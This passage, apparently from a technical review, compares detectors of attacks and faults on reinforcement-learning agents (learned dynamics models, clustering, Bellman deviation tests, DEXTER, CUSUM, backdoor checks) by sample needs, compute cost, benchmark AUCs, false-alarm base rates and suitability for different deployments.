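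That effort can be small. Mittag and colleagues typically needed about seven seconds to fit two dynamics networks. Their 30 episodes contained at most 15,000 or 30,000 transitions, depending on the environment, which is close to the 25,000 that Majadas and colleagues collected for clustering. A defender with enough data for clustering probably also has enough to fit a small dynamics model.

Majadas and colleagues also argue that clustering makes the problem manageable because it reduces the many numbers in a transition to a single distance. A learned model also reduces a transition to a single number, its prediction error.

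Clustering avoids the risk that a network generalises badly to situations missing from the recordings, but it is unclear whether this makes it a better detector. Majadas and colleagues didn't run a learned-dynamics detector, and Mittag and colleagues left clustering out of their comparison. The closest test is by Haider and colleagues, in which a learned ensemble clearly beat nearest neighbours on two of four tasks.

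### Does value-based detection match model-based detection?

Rani and Franceschetti claim that their Bellman deviation detector is as efficient as model-based detectors, up to a constant factor. They measure "detection efficiency" by the number of samples the agent must learn from before it can reliably detect an attacker who has learned from t samples, so a detector that needs fewer samples is more efficient.

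The first step is to argue that every detector needs at least order t samples. The attacker's remaining mistakes shift the expected values by order 1/√t. To notice this shift, the agent must know its own values with an error of the same order. Learning values to within ε takes at least order 1/ε² samples, so an error of order 1/√t requires at least order t samples.

This argument doesn't cover every detector, because its second step uses the condition for the paper's own detector and its third uses a limit for model-free learning. A defender who has the transition model from the system's design needs no learning samples, so CUSUM with that model is a counterexample to the bound claimed for all detectors. The proof also doesn't establish a linear relation for a defender who learns the model by counting transitions, though one is plausible because the defender's and the attacker's estimates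 both improve in proportion to the square root of the amount of data.

Their second result gives the learning time their own detector needs:

Θ( t · (1+γ)² / (1−γ)³ ),

where Θ means "in this proportion, up to a constant factor". If the attacker's t samples are spread evenly over N state-action pairs, each pair gets t/N of them, and the typical shift is of order √(N/t). The agent's error ε must be smaller than this by a factor of 1+γ. Q-learning needs about N/((1−γ)³ε²) samples to reach an error of ε, and after substitution N cancels out.

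The factor that multiplies t still depends on the discount factor γ. It is about 9 at γ = 0.4, 3,600 at γ = 0.9 and 4 million at γ = 0.99. A detector that counts transitions has no such factor, because comparing transition probabilities does not involve γ. The learning times the two methods need may therefore grow at the same rate with t but differ greatly in size.

These factors are only indicative. The proof treats the size of the rewards and future values as a constant, but future values can grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ). That growth would make the attacker's mistakes easier to notice and, in the most favourable case, reduce the factor to (1+γ)²/(1−γ), which is about 3, 36 and 400 for the same discount factors. On the other hand, the proof uses the typical shift, while guaranteed detection depends on the smallest shift. If the shifts of the 27 pairs away from the ends of the walk were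 independent and similar in scale, the smallest would usually be about a twentieth of the typical one, and the guarantee would need several hundred times as much learning.

The size of the required lead matters because an eavesdropper receives a new sample whenever the agent does. Suppose the agent has trained for a million steps before the attacker starts listening, and keeps learning afterwards. Taken literally, a required lead of 9 times as many samples would last about 125,000 steps, and a required lead of 3,600 times as many would last fewer than 300. An agent that stops learning after training would lose the required lead even sooner.

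The experiments don't test this part of the result, because Rani and Franceschetti used only γ = 0.4 and ran no model-based detector for comparison.

### Storage and computing time

The Q-function is much smaller than a complete transition table. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the table has 10 million entries and the Q-function has 10,000. The ratio of table entries to Q-function entries always equals the number of states.

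In practice the memory gap is usually smaller, since most of the 10 million entries may be zero. If each action can lead to only five states, as in the walk, the model needs just 50,000 probabilities, plus the index of the state each one belongs to. The Bellman deviation detector also has to keep a running sum and a count for each state-action pair, which adds 20,000 numbers to its 10,000 Q-values. Even the full 10 million entries take 40 megabytes at four bytes each, which is a problem for a small embedded controller but not for an ordinary computer.

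Neural networks and clusters can be about the same size. In acrobot, 1,024 cluster centres with 14 numbers and one radius each require 15,360 numbers in total. The two dynamics networks of Mittag and colleagues typically have about 15,000 parameters together, and a single network that predicts only the next state has about 7,500.

Computing time doesn't follow the labels either. These are the medians that Mittag and colleagues measured across six environments:

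| Detector | Uses a dynamics model | Fitting time | Time per transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the normal average | No | 0.003 seconds | 0.04 microseconds |
| Single forward model | Yes | 4 seconds | 0.6 microseconds |
| Mittag and colleagues' two networks | Yes | 7 seconds | 1.7 microseconds |
| Ensemble of Haider and colleagues | Yes | 44 seconds | 222 microseconds |
| DEXTER | No | 16 minutes | 18,439 microseconds |

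The fastest and slowest detectors are both model-free. DEXTER, designed by Nasvytis and colleagues, is slow because it computes many statistics for each sensor over a window of recent steps. A model called an isolation forest then scores how unusual those statistics are. On the visual game Breakout, DEXTER took 117 milliseconds to check one transition, too long for a controller that acts every 20 milliseconds.

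*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaces DEXTER's 794 statistics per sensor with two: the average over the window, and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the earlier ones. The paper reports about 600 times less computing and an accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than strong alternatives. If that saving applied to the 18 milliseconds in the table, DEEDEE would take about 31 microseconds per transition, which is fast enough for most controllers but about 18 times as long as the two dynamics networks take.

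### Direct comparisons from 2026

The widest direct comparison, by Mittag and colleagues in November 2026, covers fifteen detectors. Their own detector had the highest mean AUC, 0.958, followed by the ensemble at 0.917. The single forward model reached 0.911, DEXTER 0.905 and a simpler set of time-series features 0.898. The established learned-dynamics detectors beat the best model-free ones by only about 0.01.

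The differences were larger for the weakest disturbances, which are most relevant to attackers who want to stay hidden. On these, the paper's own detector reached 0.923, the ensemble 0.827, the single forward model 0.809 and DEXTER 0.780.

Much of the winning detector's lead may come from averaging its scores over time and not from a better model of the dynamics. The detector, by Mittag and colleagues, compares a forward prediction of the next state with a backward prediction of the previous one. A version with only the forward network had no significant difference in AUC and raised the alarm about two steps sooner, and they recommend that version. Averaging scores over 20 steps, which the ensemble does not do, gave a gain of 0.040, nearly the same as the detector's overall lead of 0.041. Averaging the ensemble's scores in the same way would test how much of the lead comes from averaging.

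In July 2026, Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated moon lander. Model-free detectors had the best AUC on five faults, including added noise, missing readings and a stuck engine control. The ensemble was best on the other four, which were delayed readings and three changes to the dynamics. This fits what the methods measure, since a model helps most when each reading looks normal but the way readings follow from actions has changed, and may add nothing when the readings look unusual.

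Both studies test detectors on faults rather than attacks, and neither includes the Bellman deviation detector or the clustering detector. Their software records rewards along with states and actions, so other researchers could add both detectors. The tests ran entirely in simulation, so they don't show how often worn parts, software updates or bad weather would cause false alarms in the field. Wu and colleagues consider it crucial to study vulnerabilities before reinforcement learning is widely used in industry and safety-critical systems.

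### Why published scores don't give a ranking

A detector's measured delay can vary widely between studies. The ensemble's mean delay was 271.9 steps in the July benchmark and 12.5 in the November comparison. The July benchmark raised an alarm only when a score exceeded every score from a set of clean recordings, while the November comparison required a score above only 95% of clean scores. The faults and environments also differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

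In the July benchmark, the ensemble had the best AUC of the eight detectors but also the longest delay. When the moon lander's dynamics changed abruptly, the ensemble reached an AUC of 0.927 and took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while the time-series features reached 0.899 and took 27 steps. Most of the other detectors had lower thresholds than the ensemble, so the delays were not measured at equal false alarm rates.

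Comparing detection delays can mislead even when detectors have the same false alarm rate per step. An alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps would take 19 steps on average to go off after an attack begins. The ensemble took 12.5 steps in November, which is only a modest improvement. DEXTER took 46 steps and the time-series features took 39, so both were slower than random alarms, although their AUCs show that they recognise disturbances. They score a window of recent steps, so their scores change slowly and their false alarms come in clusters with long quiet periods between them. To compare delays fairly, researchers would have to set every detector to the same average time between separate false alarms.

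Missed attacks also distort average delays. When a detector never raises an alarm, Mittag and colleagues calculate its delay as if it had raised one at the end of the episode. A miss therefore counts as a delay of about 333 steps in a 500-step task and about 667 steps in a 1,000-step task.

Reported AUCs also measure different things. Kazari and colleagues classify whole episodes, while *PolicyGuard* classifies single steps. Lin and colleagues count only attacks that change the agent's action. Score drift within an episode also inflates some AUCs, and correcting for it in the July benchmark lowered one detector's AUC from 0.901 to 0.539.

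The studies differ most in their attackers. Rani and Franceschetti's attacker fabricates the feedback the agent receives, while the attackers that Majadas and colleagues test add noise to the agent's observations. A detection rate measured against one kind of attack is almost no guide to the rate against the other. The figures in the first table therefore indicate roughly how each family of detectors behaves, but they don't show which is best.

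### When attacks are rare

In most experiments, attacks affect about half of the data or more, while a real system may run for months without an attack. If one episode in 1,000 is under attack, a detector that catches every attack but has a false positive rate of 3% raises about 30 false alarms for each correct one, so only about 3% of its alarms are real.

The detection rate hardly affects the share of alarms that are real. If the detector caught only 80% of attacks, that share would be 2.6% instead of 3.2%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.1%. The earlier calculation shows that setting the threshold at the largest clean score takes 999 clean episodes to reach that rate, whether or not the detector has a model. Even detectors that can learn normal behaviour from a few recordings therefore need many more clean episodes to set their thresholds.

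An operator can also combine two detectors and react only when both raise an alarm. If each has a false positive rate of 3% and they make errors independently, both raise a false alarm in only 0.09% of clean episodes. If each also catches 90% of attacks, and one episode in 1,000 is attacked, about 47% of the joint alarms are real. But two detectors that read the same sensors will often make the same errors, and an attacker has to deceive only one of them to prevent a joint alarm.

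The number of false alarms that is acceptable also depends on the response they trigger, since thirty unnecessary switches to a safe backup controller may be acceptable but thirty unnecessary shutdowns of a power plant are not.

### Which detector suits which deployment?

CUSUM is the natural choice where engineers know the system's equations, as in many industrial plants. It needs no recordings, and the operator can choose the false alarm rate in advance. Adding a watermark can allow it to detect replayed readings too, if the plant can tolerate slightly worse control.

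The owner of a robot with joint sensors rarely has exact transition probabilities but can usually record data from the robot safely, so a small forward model is the best starting point. The owner should average the model's prediction errors over a few steps and use whole clean episodes to set the detection threshold. The evidence for this choice comes from faults rather than attacks, so the owner should also train attackers against the detector before relying on it for security.

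The Bellman deviation test adds almost no overhead in a small problem with a table of Q-values and trustworthy rewards. It suits short planning horizons best, because the amount of learning it needs rises steeply with γ. Such a problem is usually also small enough to count transitions, so the test works better as a second check than as a replacement for a model. Stored transitions are most useful where only a few distinct transitions occur, as in the grid world, because any new one is then suspicious.

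Someone who has bought an agent with hidden parameters can still use learned dynamics or time-series features, since neither needs access to the policy. If the buyer is mainly worried about a backdoor, the choice depends on whether they have a large set of clean episodes, which *PolicyGuard* needs, or a simulator, which *Plan2Cleanse* needs.

An owner with full access to a camera-based agent can check the curvature at every frame, which catches many computed perturbations quickly. This check would miss replayed frames, so detecting them requires a watermark or a second sensor. In a team of agents, teammates' predictions are the better choice if the operator needs to know which member is compromised.

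If the attacker might control every signal the detector receives and know the dynamics, none of these detectors is enough, and the defender should first protect at least one sensor.
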